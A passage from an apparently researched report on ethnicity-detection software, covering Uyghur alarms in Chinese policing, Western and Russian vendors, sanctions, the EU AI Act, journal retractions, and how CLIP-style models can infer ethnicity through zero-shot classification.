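An officer decides what to do with each alarm, so defenders of such software can reply that it doesn't detain anyone. Zhou's case partly supports them, since local officials chose to be lenient, but only after guards had pulled her aside and the system had recorded the violation.

The reply also depends on officers being free to disregard the machine. Baimurat, a former police contractor in Qitai, another Xinjiang town, said in an online interview that he and his colleagues had to watch the camera monitors constantly and were punished if they missed an alert. Their superiors told them that anyone who quit would end up in the camps. He also learned that another contractor had been detained after a camera showed him seeing a detainee's plea for help and failing to report it. An officer working under those threats has a strong reason to act on an alarm even if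 he doubts it.

Technicians influence whom officers stop, too. A surveillance system described in a feasibility study for Shawan, also in Xinjiang, would have let them set the threshold for face matches by hand, without meeting the people stopped as a result.

Software that sorts faces by ethnicity can help an investigation when police already have a suspect. Gonzalez-Sosa and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid pictures of the Boston Marathon bombing suspects among a million others. Restricting the search to people with matching demographic traits moved one picture from 12,446th place to 1,746th. But in another study they cite, which used very poor photographs, a face matcher recognised only 15.2 per cent of pairs of photographs showing the same person. Filtering by gender and ethnicity raised this to 20.1 per cent when people supplied the labels, but lowered it to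 12.6 per cent when software did, although the software got each trait right about 84 per cent of the time. A Uyghur alarm reports that a member of the group has walked past, without a crime or suspect to prompt the search.

### Would a better detector do less harm?

If the vendor in the illustrative city cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09 per cent, about 49,000 people who aren't Uyghur would no longer set off alarms, but the same 900 Uyghur faces still would. Those faces would account for half of all alarms rather than 1.8 per cent, so police who used to ignore the system would have a reason to follow up every alarm. The improvement would make life easier for the majority but more dangerous for the minority, even though none of the 900 correct alarms is evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

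A bad detector is still unsafe, because officers who trust it will stop more people of every group. Kingsoft said in its defence that its software couldn't distinguish Uyghurs, but that would be no comfort to someone the software had wrongly flagged. Accuracy affects who gets stopped, but even an accurate detector wouldn't justify stopping people for their ethnicity.

Some uses of ethnicity recognition don't involve stopping anyone. Soudbakhsh and colleagues propose it for population health research and for finding bias in identity checks. In these uses, a wrong label slightly distorts a statistic, and a correct one doesn't affect the person in the picture as long as nobody can trace it back to them, so better accuracy is an improvement. When the label triggers a police alarm, the people it describes correctly are at the greatest risk of harm.

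## Did companies outside China sell or support the same thing?

Companies in the United States, Europe and Russia have sold or advertised software that sorts people by race, ethnicity or skin colour. The documented products used broad groups such as "Asian" and "Black", and none had a Uyghur category. Some American firms were more closely connected to the Chinese cases, as suppliers. Dell advertised a police laptop with a race feature, and Nvidia's chips ran the "Uyghur alert" that Huawei and Megvii tested.

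### Shops, billboards and dating apps

In August 2020 The Wall Street Journal published *The Quiet Growth of Race-Detection Software Sparks Concerns Over Bias*, which identified more than a dozen companies marketing race classification to businesses. Some were Chinese, including Hikvision and Megvii, whose Face++ service offered the feature for tracking shoppers and targeting advertisements.

*Race Recognition*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the article, describes other uses. The software firm Spectrico said billboard companies combined its product with gaze tracking to learn which groups looked at their advertisements. Dating apps used such software to check that they had labelled users' race correctly. Cognitec, a German face-recognition company, offered retailers a count of visitors by race, age and gender. It also had police customers, but said nobody had used the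 race function.

A shop that only counts its visitors by ethnicity doesn't stop anyone, but a retailer could use the same labels to charge some groups more. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Journal that using AI to identify ethnicity "seems more likely to harm than help".

Some companies had already given up ethnicity detection. Biometric Update's *Biometrics-based retail analytics launched by TouchByte and Collective Intel, deployed by VSBLTY* lists Kairos, Sightcorp and Facewatch among them. Facewatch, a British firm whose shop cameras look for suspected thieves on a watch list, had the most police-like product of the three. An undated page on Kairos's website lists ethnicity among its features, but the page may predate the company's decision. Microsoft later withdrew several face attributes, including age and gender, from its service. Zak Doffman, who ran the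 surveillance company Digital Barriers, told the Journal that firms had become less willing to discuss demographic analysis, so the Journal's count probably missed some.

### IBM and the New York police

IBM's product was closer to what Chinese police wanted, because IBM developed it with a police force. Type Investigations (2018), an investigative newsroom, and The Intercept reconstructed the project from confidential IBM documents and interviews with engineers. IBM joined a surveillance programme in Manhattan as a subcontractor in 2007. IBM's software took stills of passers-by from video and tagged them with details such as clothing colour, so an officer could search hours of footage for people in red shirts.

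By 2012 IBM was using police footage of thousands of New Yorkers, without their knowledge, to develop searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. It released some of these functions to other customers in 2013. A 2017 version for body cameras added "ethnicity" tags, including "Asian", "Black" and "White".

The New York Police Department confirmed that it had given IBM video and that a few counterterrorism officers had an early version of IBM's software with the skin-tone search. Peter Donald, a spokesperson for the department, said it had told the officers not to test that feature, to avoid any appearance of racial profiling. He added that the department turned down an upgrade in 2016 or early 2017 because it could search by ethnicity. Rick Kjeldsen, who worked on the project at IBM, called the department's account misleading and said IBM would not have explored the feature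 if the police had said they didn't want it.

Both accounts could be partly true. The department may have been happy for IBM to develop the search and decided only later that using it was too risky. Its refusal didn't keep the feature off the market. Campus police at California State University, Northridge, bought IBM's software after a reseller cited the New York project. A captain in the force said that filtering footage by features such as clothing, hair colour and skin tone had helped detectives find two suspects in a sexual assault case. The force had also placed cameras along a route that student protesters sometimes took.

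That search, unlike a Uyghur alarm, began with a reported crime. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a US legal institute, imagined how police could use the same stored tags after a terrorist attack to find anyone who looked Muslim and call those people in for questioning. IBM's users had to choose from a fixed menu of tags, whereas police now search for people by typing a description into software from the US camera company Flock.

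IBM declined to comment on its use of the New York footage. It said it had been one of the first companies to adopt principles of trust and transparency for AI, and that it was releasing annotations for more than a million images because face analysis lacked diverse data. More diverse data might make a skin-tone search more accurate, but the critics objected to police being able to search by skin tone at all.

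IBM withdrew its video analytics product in 2019, after further press scrutiny. According to Type Investigations (2019), police had also used the technology in drug-related operations in Davao City in the Philippines, where Human Rights Watch had found evidence of apparent police complicity in death squads. IBM would not say whether it had checked the human rights risks before that sale.

### A "basic feature"

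Dahua has customers outside China. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023) reports that more than 100 US state and city governments have used Hikvision or Dahua equipment, some of it in schools and police departments. It also reports that an internet scan found 12,916 Dahua cameras in Toronto and Montreal, though such a scan can't detect which analysis the owners have switched on.

VOA's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'* (2023) reports IPVM's finding that Dahua was selling skin-colour analysis in Europe. The guide to one of Dahua's software platforms listed the possible skin colours as yellow, black and white. Dahua defended the analysis as a basic feature of a security system.

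An undated statement on Dahua's US website makes that defence harder to accept, because it doesn't class skin colour as a basic feature like glasses. The statement divides recognition technology into two types. One detects generic things such as glasses or motorcycles and is widely accepted. The other infers attributes of a person, such as skin colour and ethnicity. Dahua admits that its engineers researched this second type, but says it never provided it to any customer "for the purpose of racial or ethnic identification".

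The field's "yellow" value is a racial category, not a description of anyone's skin. This weakens the argument Dahua could make that the field only describes a person's appearance, like the colour of a coat, and becomes racial identification only if the customer uses it that way.

*Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* (IPVM, 2021) found similar ethnicity fields in product descriptions and programmers' guides from four Russian suppliers, AxxonSoft, NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs. AxxonSoft's guide still used the terms "Mongoloid" and "Negroid". *'Racist' facial recognition sparks ethical concerns in Russia* (Bacchi, 2021) found no indication that Russian police had used the software to target minorities. But AxxonSoft and Tevian said that law enforcement agencies used their products, usually to find suspects from a description.

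VisionLabs said it had built its "ethnicity estimator" to check that its face recognition worked equally well for everyone, and had never sold a licence for it. NtechLab also cited the need to avoid bias and said it had never delivered the function to a customer. Checking for bias is a good reason to use such a tool internally, but not to advertise it to customers, as VisionLabs did.

AxxonSoft disabled the function and said it had come in "inadvertently" with other companies' engines. It later named Tevian and VisionLabs as the suppliers. Both statements can be true if VisionLabs included the function in its general face-recognition package, but that would mean the function was distributed outside the laboratory.

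Tevian said that its ethnicity detection function wasn't very popular and was often meant as a "check mark" on the list of features that buyers compare. The company didn't know which of its partners used it. In China, police tenders gave vendors a reason to offer the function, but Tevian's account suggests that ordinary competition between suppliers can be reason enough.

AxxonSoft also argued that its software couldn't distinguish Central Asian migrants from Russian citizens, many of whom belong to minorities themselves. This is little protection, because police looking for migrants might settle for the label "Asian" and stop the citizens too. Tevian's chief executive, Vadim Konushin, said the software was too imprecise for officers to receive automatic alerts about minorities, and called the prospect "frightful". Police in Sanmenxia had been checking residents automatically at least two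 years earlier.

### Dell and Yitu's laptop

A 2019 post on Dell's official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, promoted a "military-grade" AI laptop with "all-race recognition", according to Kang (2025), *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*. The article presents an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, government blueprints, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* lists Yitu as Dell's partner and Chinese police as the intended customers.

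The phrase may mean that the laptop sorts faces by race, or that its face recognition works on people of every race, which would be an ordinary claim about quality. Yitu makes the first reading more plausible, because The New York Times had named it that year among the companies working on Uyghur detection. But the investigation doesn't report which categories the software used, or that any police force bought the laptop. Dell answered that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with US export controls, which doesn't explain the phrase.

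DNA test kits raise the same ambiguity. Until August 2025, on a website aimed at Chinese police, the US company Thermo Fisher described its kits as "designed" for China's population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The company says the kits work across diverse populations and can't distinguish ethnic groups. But its website also featured a Chinese police researcher who had discussed using them to identify Uyghur and Manchu populations.

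The table compares the companies that sold or advertised the label itself with the Chinese vendors' Uyghur detection.

| Seller | Buyers | Categories | Documented use | Response to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese vendors of Uyghur detection | Mainly Chinese police and local governments | Uyghur, non-Uyghur | Routine checks of residents, supplier unknown | Mostly denials and deleted documents |
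| IBM | US police and campus police | Skin tone; later Asian, Black, White | Search for suspects on one campus | Withdrew the product in 2019 |
| Cognitec, Spectrico | Retailers, advertisers | Race | Audience statistics, according to Spectrico | Still offered it in 2020 |
| Four Russian suppliers | Businesses and authorities | Mostly four broad groups | None confirmed | AxxonSoft disabled it |
| Dahua in Europe | Security customers | Yellow, black, white | None confirmed | Defended it |
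| Dell and Yitu | Chinese police | Unclear | None confirmed | Dell cited export compliance |

Broad categories can do harm when police use them. Jerome Greco, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, described how software might match a vague description, such as a young Black man in a hoodie, to someone walking near a crime scene. Officers could then find a reason to stop him without mentioning the software. He would still have a lawyer and a court hearing, even if neither the lawyer nor the judge learned why the police had noticed him. Vera Zhou, the student whom police in Xinjiang held for months, had no formal legal proceedings.

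### Chips, servers and other general parts

Nvidia didn't sell ethnicity detection. The Huawei-Megvii report says the tests ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4 processor, and praises it for speeding up deep learning. The Chengmai contract of December 2022 included at least eight Nvidia T4 processors, according to Candid.Technology. These chips do the arithmetic for any neural network, and a chip maker can't tell from an order whether the customer's software detects ethnicity.

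Nvidia told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products", which is a reasonable answer about Chengmai. As The China Project notes, US rules had barred sales to Hikvision since October 2019, but the county gave the contract to another company, which may have bought the chips from a distributor or second-hand.

Nvidia's defence is weaker for the years before 2019. In a September 2017 blog post, since deleted, Nvidia wrote that its P4 chips made Huawei's video product 22 times faster, according to IPVM. The Associated Press reports that Nvidia and Intel also worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until the sanctions. So Nvidia knew that its chips were going into surveillance, though there is no evidence that it knew about the Uyghur alert. Huawei's similar defence, that it supplied only general-purpose products, is less justified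 because Huawei had tested the alert itself.

In December 2020 the leaders of the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2020) asked Nvidia and Intel whether they knew that their chips would help to power a supercomputer used for mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Nvidia later told the Associated Press that it doesn't make surveillance systems and doesn't work with police in China, but it didn't address its own earlier post about a Chinese police institute that used its chips for surveillance research. Intel said it would "act swiftly" on any "credible misuse".

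General software may have contributed more to the repression than any of the race fields sold abroad. Landasoft, a Shanghai company, used to sell Chinese police IBM's i2, a program for analysing police data. It then based its own product on i2, and that product powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police database in Xinjiang. Administrators there scored residents out of 100 and could deduct points for being Uyghur.

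IBM says that it broke with Landasoft in 2014, barred sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet in 2015, and has no record of i2 sales to the Xinjiang police. Leaked emails show that its agents in China did sell i2 to the Xinjiang police. Both could be accurate, because IBM's records might not include sales by resellers.

Dell falls between the two kinds of seller, because a laptop is a general product but the advertisement promoted the race feature. US law has mostly followed the distinction between police equipment and general products. The United States banned exports of military and policing gear to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban doesn't account for general-purpose products that police can also use.

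## What did exposure, sanctions, bans and retractions change?

Between 2019 and 2026, journalists, governments and scientific publishers acted against ethnicity detection or the companies behind it. Vendors deleted documents and lost some foreign business, and the EU banned many uses of the technology within its territory. No published evidence shows that any Chinese police force stopped using ethnicity detection as a result.

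### Exposure

Vendors usually responded to exposure first by deleting something. Huawei took down the test report on the "Uyghur alert" shortly after IPVM asked about it, but the story still damaged the company's reputation, as IPVM recorded. Within days Antoine Griezmann, a French footballer who then played for Barcelona, ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei. He explained why to his 30 million Instagram followers and asked the company to go beyond denials and use its influence against the repression of Uyghurs. A week after the story, Tommy Zwicky, vice-president of communications at Huawei Denmark, resigned and told a Danish journalist that he couldn't explain the alarms.

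Huawei's French branch responded to Griezmann with the company's usual defence that it makes only general-purpose technology. The company also promised to "further optimize" its internal management but did not say how.

Megvii had already tried to reassure investors by naming Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee in the prospectus for a failed stock market listing. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he was invited in mid-2019, declined later that year and never joined. Megvii may have expected him to accept, but it told investors he was already a member.

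Exposure had more effect on companies whose customers could easily leave. IBM withdrew its product, AxxonSoft disabled the function, and Alibaba said it had removed every ethnic tag. Dahua risked losing Bosch, the German engineering group, which sold Dahua-made cameras. Biometric Update's *Bosch considers dumping Dahua cameras after biometric ethnicity-warning revelations* reports that Bosch was looking into the "Uyghur warnings" and had reminded its suppliers to follow its code of conduct. Bosch accounted for little of Dahua's income, but losing it could have hurt Dahua's image outside China.

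Public buyers in Britain paid less attention. Biometric Update also summarises freedom-of-information replies that the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected from 52 councils. About two-thirds had bought equipment from Hikvision or Dahua. Only one had a policy against buying certain technology from companies based in China, and it still used a Hikvision video recorder. Councils buy cameras to watch car parks and high streets, and could easily overlook a function that nobody had switched on in Britain.

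Chinese police, the main buyers of the Uyghur label, had no reason to drop a vendor for selling a feature they had asked for. That may be why Hikvision's ethnicity detection appeared in a county contract two years after the company said it had removed the function.

### US trade restrictions

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Exporters need a government licence to send US goods, software or technology to a listed organisation. Twenty of the organisations were police bodies in Xinjiang, and the other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. The department said it listed them for their role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. It added CloudWalk and Intellifusion in 2020, Tiandy in December 2022 and Uniview in December 2024.

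The process was slow in Uniview's case. IPVM found the Uyghur field in Uniview's software kit in 2020, but the US government was still only considering sanctions when IPVM later published its long investigation of the company. Huawei had been on the US Entity List since May 2019, but not because of the Uyghurs.

The 2019 listing didn't stop vendors from offering the function. Both Dahua documents that advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings" came after the company was listed. The export restriction only made American components harder to buy. It gave Dahua no direct reason to drop the feature, because it didn't make new business depend on doing so.

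Even that effect was partial. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* found that Xinjiang police bodies appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives from the American companies Seagate and Western Digital in early to mid-2022, including some models designed for surveillance video. That is few for a region of 26 million people, and a distributor may have supplied the drives from stock or from abroad, so the purchases don't prove that the manufacturers broke the rules. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, reported in May that government documents on Xinjiang data centres from 2024 and 2025 referred to American and Taiwanese technology. Some of that hardware may have been below the performance thresholds for export controls. C4ADS proposed adding China Telecom to the Entity List and requiring checks after shipment on where such equipment ends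 up.

Two other American measures restricted sales by Hikvision and Dahua, mainly for network security reasons. A 2018 defence law barred federal agencies from buying their video equipment, starting in August 2019. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving their new surveillance equipment for the US market. The Security Industry Association, the sector's US trade body, expelled Dahua. These steps reduced the companies' sales and standing in the United States, where no one had documented the Uyghur-detection function in use.

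The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* argues for combining procurement, export and investment bans. Together, these would put more pressure on Hikvision, which sells cameras worldwide, than the loss of American chips alone. But the state is Hikvision's controlling shareholder and the police are a major customer, so the company could give up foreign sales rather than yield to the pressure.

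### What the procurement records show

In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a C4ADS report published on 29 September, Kondi (2026) examined what Chinese authorities in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong have been buying. Kondi concludes that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment, are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology, and buy largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment despite the sanctions.

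The dataset holds more than 346,000 procurement records. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, a Newsweek newsletter (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), lists the periods they cover, which differ by region. The records from Xinjiang's government run from September 2020 to April 2025, so all of them are later than Hikvision's sanctions listing in 2019, but most are earlier than Uniview's in December 2024. They are therefore good evidence that Hikvision survived sanctions as a supplier, but weaker evidence that Uniview did.

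To find relevant contracts, C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms such as "facial recognition" and "big data". It kept only records with at least two of the terms, because one alone could appear in a tender for school computers. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), an article in the religious-freedom magazine Bitter Winter, reports that the search flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, about 0.3 per cent of the region's records. Police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them, or 15 per cent. That share looks low given the finding that police are the main buyers, but they could still be the largest single kind of buyer, or other regions could account for the difference. C4ADS also cautions that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites, which would hide police purchases more than those of a school or hospital.

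The largest supplier on the Xinjiang list, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had 14 of the 368 contracts. China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had ten and CCS Public Information Industry had seven. Together they held 8 per cent, so the business is spread over many local companies.

This helps to explain how sanctioned manufacturers can go on supplying police. For example, a county police bureau might hire a local contractor, which buys Hikvision cameras from a Chinese wholesaler and installs them. No American company takes part, so the export restriction doesn't apply to these sales. The Entity List never banned Chinese customers from buying Chinese cameras, so the arrangement doesn't evade it. Kondi argues that measures aimed only at named manufacturers become less effective as China's own industry grows, and recommends measures aimed at distributors and end users. The telecommunications companies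 would be the easiest distributors to target because there are only three, whereas a small contractor can close and reopen under another name.

The study offers one clue about ethnicity detection, because the search terms that Tatlow and Feng list include "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The phrase resembles the Uyghur alert in the Huawei-Megvii test, but it would cover all 55 of China's recognised minorities. Tatlow and Feng describe the terms as ones in common use within the surveillance system, so C4ADS presumably expected to find this one in official papers. However, Tatlow and Feng don't report how many records contain it. The phrase is a reason to look for such purchases after 2020, but it doesn't by itself show that any police bureau made one.

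### The European ban

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is aimed at the function itself. It prohibits companies and public bodies from selling, putting into service or using a biometric categorisation system, meaning software that sorts people on the basis of biometric data, in order to infer any of six things about an individual:

- race
- political opinions
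- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life
- sexual orientation

In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains that software can extract information such as race without the person's knowledge. It gives the example of someone refused a service because of their supposed race, and regards this kind of sorting as a violation of human dignity.

The ban applies only when five conditions all hold, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think-tank. Someone must sell or use an AI system, it must be a biometric categorisation system, it must categorise individuals, it must do so from their biometric data, and it must infer one of the listed traits. The table applies these conditions to several cases from the guidelines, as the Forum describes them, and to a police camera added for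 comparison.

| Use | Prohibited? |
|---|---|
| Inferring a person's race from their voice | Yes |
| A live police camera labelling each passer-by's race | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Inferring religion from facial features or tattoos | Yes |
| Estimating the ethnic mix of a group without singling anyone out | No |
| Sorting people by skin or eye colour | No |
| Labelling a lawfully acquired dataset to check for bias | No |

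The exemption for groups is technically awkward. A shop's visitor counter that reports "30 per cent of visitors were Asian" usually gets the figure by classifying each face and adding up the results. Whether the counter is legal may depend on whether the law applies only to the final report or also to the labelling of each person.

Skin colour raises a similar difficulty. The guidelines appear to permit software that sorts people by it, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that software with a field value of "yellow", like Dahua's European product, infers race.

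The list also includes "race" but not "ethnicity", although EU data protection law protects "racial or ethnic origin". A vendor could argue that the ban doesn't cover a Uyghur label because Uyghurs are an ethnic group. This would be a poor defence, since a face classifier relies on the physical appearance that people associate with race. Even if the defence succeeded, the vendor would still face strict requirements. The Forum notes that the AI Act classes systems for inferring traits protected by data protection law as high-risk when the ban doesn't cover them.

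The Act is least clear about police. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, then adds "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". On their own, those words could exempt police altogether. The Commission reads them more narrowly, as covering datasets that police obtained lawfully. The Forum's examples include sorting suspected child abuse images by age, gender, scars or tattoos to identify victims.

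On the Commission's reading, police couldn't use a camera that raises an alarm whenever someone of a certain race walks past. The rule for recorded footage is less clear, because police could argue that lawfully recorded video is a dataset and that searching it for people of one race is "filtering". They would still have to comply with a separate EU directive on police data, which forbids profiling that leads to discrimination by race or ethnic origin. The Commission's guidelines don't bind judges, so a court may have to settle the question.

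Two other limits matter more for the kind of use documented in China. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, which is how a government would probably justify a programme like the one in Xinjiang. It also defines "placing on the market" as supplying the EU market, so a European company that sold ethnicity detection only to a foreign police force, for use abroad, would seem to escape the ban.

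The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, with effect from 27 July according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's regulator. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 5(1)(g) did not change. The amendments added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

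A company breaks the new bans if its system is intended to produce the forbidden output. It also breaks them if that output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how it built the system and it hasn't taken adequate precautions. Article 5(1)(g), the older ban, lacks this second test, and the Forum's analysis treats a system's objective and design as central. The developer of a general model that happens to be able to infer race therefore probably doesn't break Article 5(1)(g) merely by selling the model, but a customer who uses it to sort people by race could.

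The amendments also add Article 4a, which allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, including in systems that aren't high-risk, if they meet six conditions. The conditions include having no adequate alternative data, giving no other party access, and deleting the data after correcting the bias. A company can therefore test its own face recognition on labelled faces, but it can't rely on this article to publish them as a dataset like FairFace. This reduces the risk that somebody reuses the labels to train a detector, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test.

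### China's own rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued rules on face recognition that took effect in June 2025. The rules require organisations to have a specific purpose and a real need for the technology, and allow face-recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it.

These rules may protect people from shops or employers that want to scan faces without good reason. They offer little protection against a Uyghur alarm, because police would justify it as public security, and the ministry that helped write the rules also drafted the "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" standard. The rules also mainly cover identifying individuals, which ethnicity detection doesn't do.

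### Journals and retractions

Research on minority faces drew on international science as well as Chinese funding. Coda Story reported that journals in the United States and Europe were publishing papers on recognising Uyghur faces, and that prominent American AI researchers, including one from Microsoft, gave keynote speeches at a biometrics conference in Xinjiang in 2018. Local police co-wrote a paper at that conference on finding "terrorism" and "extreme religion" in Uyghur text. In 2020 Nature published an investigation into the ethics of face recognition research, which brought the dispute to a wider scientific readership.

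Much of the argument was about the Dalian paper on Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. It appeared online in August 2018 and attracted little notice until May 2019, when Os Keyes, a graduate student, tweeted about it. Wiley, the publisher, first defended the paper by saying it was about a technology, not its applications. Researchers often make this defence, and it is reasonable for a general method, such as a better way to train networks. It is weaker for a paper whose categories are three ethnic groups, two of them persecuted minorities.

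Curtin University, where co-author Wanquan Liu had worked, asked for a retraction in August 2021. IPVM describes the documents behind the request. The consent form had no date or signature and gave the students little information about the research except that it was "non-commercial". The approval letter from Dalian Minzu University was dated two months after the team had submitted the paper. Liu declined to answer some of Curtin's questions, fell ill during the inquiry and resigned. Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou lists him as a professor from May 2021.

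Wiley didn't retract the paper then. In January 2022 it published a note on Wang and colleagues, which removed the author's affiliation with Curtin and stated that Curtin didn't endorse the research. The note also stated that the authors had ethics and consent approval from Dalian, but didn't give the date of the letter. In March 2024, the journal published *Correction to "Expression of Concern" (2024)*, which updated its earlier warning to readers. The notice explains that the authors had said they collected the pictures in 2014, but papers from 2010 onwards seem to use the same ones. It also objects to a reused figure, but doesn't address whether anyone should publish methods for recognising Uyghurs.

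Another publisher, the engineering association IEEE, did retract a study that used the same collection of faces. Its reasons were that someone had deleted the database, so the results couldn't be checked, and that the authors hadn't answered when it asked about consent. If no one kept a copy, the deletion may have limited reuse of the faces more than the retraction did.

A paper's data can remain available after the paper is retracted. The Intercept (2021) reported that Springer Nature had retracted a paper based on almost 40,000 DNA profiles from China, and two others for similar reasons. The anonymised profiles remained in a publicly searchable German database, and more than two dozen other papers had already used the findings. Yves Moreau, who also led the campaign for these retractions, said that journals should look beyond informed consent and refuse work with clear links to serious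 harm.

Editors understandably prefer to test for consent because they can ask for a form and a date and apply the same rule to every author. Judging harm means predicting what police will do with a method. But a consent test would let the same study through if the students had signed a proper form, and students at a state university may not feel free to refuse. Moreau wants to block certain kinds of research from China on vulnerable groups. A rule based on country alone would not cover the same research from elsewhere and would also block studies of bias or disease, so the subject and likely user of the research make a better test than the author's country.

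Research on recognising ethnicity from faces continued despite these measures. In March 2022, Biometric Update reported on a new paper that compared neural networks for the task and looked for faster hardware to run them, partly to make large stores of photographs and video easier to search. The retractions also came too late to affect the first products, which predated the Dalian paper.

### Which measures reached the software

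The responses mostly affected documents and sales. The few reported changes to the software came from the vendors' own announcements.

| Response | What it changed | Change to the software itself |
|---|---|---|
| Press exposure | Manuals, product pages, sponsors, some partners | Alibaba, Hikvision and AxxonSoft reported removing or disabling it |
| US export restrictions | Sellers' access to American parts | None documented |
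| US buying and approval bans | Hikvision's and Dahua's sales in the United States | None documented |
| EU ban | What companies may sell and customers may use in the EU | None documented in China |
| China's 2025 rules | Duties on organisations that scan faces | None documented |
| Journal notices and retractions | The status of papers, one affiliation | None documented |

Even a vendor that removes ethnicity detection as promised gives up very little, because the part specific to ethnicity can be tiny and the company keeps the underlying face network for its other products. An engineer can delete that part in one firmware update and restore it in the next, and a buyer can ask for it in a tender that never appears online. To confirm a removal, an outsider would have to test the software on the cameras that police use, and none of the measures gives anyone the right to do that in China.

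## What can multimodal foundation models infer about ethnicity without being trained to?

A foundation model's ability to infer ethnicity comes from general training on pictures and text, so its developer can't remove it by deleting a field from the software, as a camera maker can. In published tests, a small classifier trained on top of such a model sorted faces into four broad groups with up to 96 per cent accuracy. The best openly available chat models are right about 70 per cent of the time when simply asked to choose among seven groups. No published test seems to measure whether any of these models can identify a specific people such as the Uyghurs.

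### Learning from captions

Many later models copy the design of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or reuse parts of it. To build CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million pictures from the web and used the text that accompanied each one instead of labelling them by hand (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, mostly drawn from the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs of picture and text for each.

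CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so a computer can compare a picture with a sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The computer compares every picture in the batch with every text, which makes more than a billion comparisons, and adjusts both networks so that the true pairs become more similar and the false ones less. This is called contrastive training. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and text j, and c is a scaling factor that the computer also learns, the penalty for picture i is:

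−log( e^(c·s_ii) / (e^(c·s_i1) + … + e^(c·s_iN)) )

This is the same softmax penalty that an attribute classifier uses, except that the categories are the N captions in the batch. Training adds a corresponding penalty for each text, based on how well the model matches it to its own picture.

The procedure makes no explicit use of ethnicity, but web captions often name nationalities, festivals, languages and places. If the words "Korean wedding" help match a caption to the right picture out of 32,768, training pushes the networks to learn what such pictures have in common, including clothes, decorations and probably faces. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of an open collection of captioned web images, describes the same mechanism with insults. If many pictures of women come with derogatory text, the model learns to associate the two.

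### Sorting pictures with typed captions

A model trained this way can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples. The user writes one caption per category, the text network embeds each caption, and the model measures how similar each embedding is to the picture's. It then multiplies the similarities by the scaling factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies softmax to turn the results into probabilities.

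Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.26 with "a person with a hat" and 0.24 with "a person without a hat". Multiplying by 100 gives 26 and 24. The probability of a hat is then:

e^26 / (e^26 + e^24) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

The other caption gets the remaining 12 per cent. A gap of only 0.02 in similarity has become a fairly confident answer.

Softmax always divides 100 per cent among the captions on offer, and the split depends only on the gaps between their similarities. A photograph of an empty car park with similarities of 0.12 and 0.10 would therefore also get 88 per cent for "a person with a hat". Adding a caption changes the percentages. If the user adds "a person with an umbrella" to the original example and its similarity is 0.27, the umbrella gets about 71 per cent and the hat falls to 26 per cent.

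Each caption's embedding has the same mathematical role as the weights in the optician's glasses detector. The optician needed a large set of labelled faces to find those weights, but a CLIP user gets the embedding by typing a sentence.

### OpenAI's own tests

Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP classifies race in the FairFace photographs. In the zero-shot test, they gave it only the names of the groups. They also trained a linear probe on CLIP's embeddings, using FairFace's labels. The table shows the share of faces whose race each method got right, with FairFace's own classifier for comparison.

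| Method | White faces | All other faces |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 58.3% | 91.3% |
| CLIP, linear probe | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| FairFace's own classifier | 93.7% | 75.4% |

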